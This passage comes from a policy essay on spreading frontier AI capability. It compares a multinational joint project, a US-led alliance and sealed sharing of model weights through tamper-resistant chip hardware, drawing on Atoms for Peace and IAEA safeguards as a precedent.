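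The rival might also prefer money to chips. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceXAI had the least compute of five leading developers in 2025, yet the group it belongs to now rents some of its data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google. A reservation rule would have to stop recipients from leasing the chips straight back to the leader.

### A joint project without the United States or China

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published through Oxford University's AI governance initiative, proposes that "bridge powers" build a frontier developer together. These are countries with substantial AI talent and resources but too little scale to stay at the frontier alone. The paper compares a joint project with three other ways to get advanced AI. A country that buys access to closed models can be cut off. Open models lag behind and may become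 scarcer as governments grow more worried about security. Countries that each back a national champion duplicate one another's spending. In a joint project, members would share the fixed cost of training, and each would be guaranteed access.

The members would pool chips, researchers and expert-labelled data. They would decide whether to license the resulting models, run them centrally for all members, or release them openly. The blueprint assumes licences, with rights that might be equal or depend on what each country contributed. Members could also share the project's trade secrets, which would help them build later models.

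This would spread frontier AI by adding a developer, without requiring the current leader to share anything. The main doubt is whether the newcomer could keep up. The blueprint projects that a leading computing cluster will cost $5.7 billion in 2026 and $20.6 billion in 2028. It warns that such figures are unreliable and that staying at the frontier takes repeated spending. OpenAI's compute bill for 2026 is more than twice the 2028 figure. The blueprint also expected five gigafactories with over 100,000 chips each by 2027, a date that now looks too early.

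Its argument about talent is encouraging but weakly supported. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That count includes people who left long ago for American labs, and nobody knows how many would return. Citation counts also reflect past papers more than current skill at training large models.

### An alliance led by the United States

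Belfield's July 2025 proposal would include the current leader. The United States, its allies and private companies would fund the largest training runs together. Allies would contribute money, energy and their parts of the chip supply chain, which would give them some leverage over the terms.

He ranks this partnership above both a private project and a purely American one for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding races and resisting misuse. He ranks it second for security, because more people would have access to secrets, and last for feasibility. These rankings are his own judgments, which he offers as a contribution to a debate he considers unsettled.

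Belfield expects Washington to consult its allies but keep the final decision, which seriously weakens the partnership as a diffusion remedy. He points out that Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project but had no say in its decisions and were denied access to the atomic bomb afterwards. An ally that can't run the model without American permission could lose it as suddenly as foreign customers lost Fable 5 in June 2026.

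The partnership would also try to lengthen its lead over everyone outside it. Belfield sees this as an advantage, because a project well ahead of its rivals can spend time on safety. Countries left out would find the lead harder to close than it is now.

### Running a model on another state's chips

Access is more useful to an ally if nobody can withdraw it, but a state that hands over model weights can't control what happens to them. A proposed technology called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, might avoid this trade-off. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-resistant case with a second processor, which would enforce agreed rules and could prove to outsiders what the chip had done or would do.

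Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a series of reports on the technology, consider how it could keep one state from getting too far ahead in AI. They call such arrangements "balance of power guarantees". Some would cap the size of models or the amount of compute, and others would give states a veto over each other's training runs. One would require the leader to share its model. With the components they describe, the sharing would work roughly like this:

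1. The receiving state's device proves to the owner that it is genuine, that nobody has tampered with it, and that it is running the agreed rules.
2. The owner encrypts the weights so that only approved devices can unlock them, and sends them over.
3. The device unlocks and runs the model inside its sealed case. Users in the receiving state send requests and get answers, and the owner sees neither.
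4. The device refuses to export the weights or remove the model's safeguards. If someone tries to open the case, it disables itself.
5. The owner has no off switch. States can change the rules only if all of them, or a large fraction, sign the change.

The recipient would get much of the independence that comes with having the weights, but couldn't pass them on:

| | Hosted access | Copy of the weights | Sealed copy |
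|---|---|---|---|
| Whose chips run the model | Owner's | Recipient's | Recipient's |
| Owner can see the requests | Yes | No | No |
| Owner can end access | Yes | No | No |
| Recipient can copy or alter the model | No | Yes | Only if the seal fails |

Joint holding of the leader's model could considerably narrow its lead over a recipient with plenty of chips, since the recipient's researchers could use the model without the leader monitoring or rationing their use. The recipient would still need its own training methods to build the next model.

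Privacy makes misuse harder to detect and stop. If the recipient used the model to plan a cyberattack, the owner wouldn't know, and if researchers later found a way around the safeguards, the owner couldn't withdraw the model. The recipient could also train its own model on the answers, and the owner couldn't detect this by looking for suspicious accounts. A sealed copy therefore suits a government that the owner trusts not to misuse the model but doesn't trust to keep it secret.

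### What the hardware still needs

When Aarne and Petrie wrote in April 2025, nobody had built a version of this hardware that rival states could trust. They considered most commercial security chips too weak for a contest between governments. The tamper-resistant casing is particularly hard because engineers have fewer ways to prove that a physical barrier works than to check a chip's logic. Two rival blocs might each supply a security processor, and the device would lock if the two gave different results.

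States would also need inspectors in the factories and a register of AI chips, chip plants and data centres. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing about one finished device in 1,000 in great detail. If a saboteur slipped 1,000 doctored devices into production, the tests would have a 63% chance of catching at least one. If there were just one doctored device, the chance of catching it would be 0.1%, and one may be enough to steal a model. Assigning devices to customers at random would make it harder for a saboteur to get hold of the doctored ones, but it wouldn't stop a receiving state from working for years on devices in its own buildings.

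The hardware also can't easily make a leader share. In principle, a leader's own chips could block a new model from running until other states had received it. Aarne and Petrie think this would be difficult without a trusted third party to hold the model, so they expect political pressure to enforce sharing, perhaps in return for a market price. They also concede that leading states would much rather make a narrower promise, such as not using AI to undermine other countries' nuclear deterrents. Followers would have to press for sharing early, before they fell too far behind to have bargaining power.

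### Atoms for Peace

Governments have tried exchanging access for safeguards before. In a December 1953 speech to the United Nations, later known as "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers help other countries use atomic energy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed the United States to cooperate with other countries in this way. The United States supplied dozens of them with research reactors or fuel, trained foreign scientists and declassified a great deal of technical information. Recipients promised to use this help only for peaceful purposes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, gradually took over much of the work of checking that they kept this promise.

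IAEA inspectors compare a country's records with the material present, and use seals and cameras to detect changes between visits. This works fairly well for sites that a country declares. In 1992 the agency's samples showed that North Korea's account of its plutonium was wrong. But for a long time inspectors had little power to look elsewhere. After the Gulf War of 1991 they discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had visited regularly. The agency then sought wider powers, which apply only in countries that accept them.

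India's case was different because the key reactor had no international inspection. Canada agreed to supply it in 1956, before the IAEA existed, and the United States supplied the heavy water it needed. India promised peaceful use, but the deal didn't require inspections. India then built its own plant to extract plutonium from the used fuel, using a method the United States had declassified. On 18 May 1974, it exploded a device made with the reactor's plutonium. India called this a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and said it had kept its promise.

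Canada stopped its nuclear cooperation with India, but it couldn't take back the reactor, which ran until 2010, or what Indian engineers had learned. The main nuclear supplier countries formed a group to tighten their export rules, especially for technology that can produce bomb material.

Most countries that received civilian nuclear help never built a bomb, so the bargain generally held. But India's test shows the danger of promising access before settling the inspections. A sharing agreement for AI would need to define forbidden uses more precisely than the word "peaceful" does, and start the safeguards before the first model arrived. It should also assume that recipients will learn to build the technology themselves, which was a danger for nuclear suppliers but is partly the aim of a diffusion remedy.

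Inspection would be harder for AI in one important respect. If a country diverts plutonium, an inspector can find that some is missing, but stealing a copy of a model's weights leaves the original in place. Nuclear safeguards are mostly meant to detect diversion in time for other countries to respond, while the seals on AI chips would have to prevent the theft of weights.

### Whether a joint project concentrates power

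A joint project could end up more powerful than any company it replaced. The later stages of Belfield's plan would merge the remaining frontier projects into the partnership. Customers in the member countries would then have no rival developer to turn to if the project became slow, careless or abusive.

Belfield replies that a joint project would be harder to misuse, because allies and investors would demand information before they paid for it, and no single leader could easily plan a surprise attack in secret. Abecassis and colleagues also argue that countries with different interests would find it hard to agree on withholding a model from everyone else. Both arguments are plausible but depend on members having real power. A country that can only complain, or leave and lose its access, is a weak check on the country that runs the data centre. Having a sealed copy of the model on its own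 chips would help, because the country could then object to a decision and keep using the model.

The hardware could create another concentration of power, since whoever writes the rules for the world's AI chips can decide who may train which models. Aarne and Petrie would require broad agreement for any change and keep baseline rules as a fallback. If every state has a veto, no majority can use the chips against a minority, but one state can also block an urgent safety fix.

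International checks do little to protect people from their own government. Forethought warned that a government with a powerful model that no outsider can monitor might use it against its opponents. A sharing treaty could require each recipient to let a domestic body outside the executive inspect the recipient's use of the model.

Keeping independent developers in business would be a further check. The Oxford blueprint is better than Belfield's plan here, because it would create a competitor to the American and Chinese companies without absorbing them. But under the blueprint, the members' AI companies would mostly adapt the shared models and build applications, so the joint project might face little competition at the frontier within the member countries.
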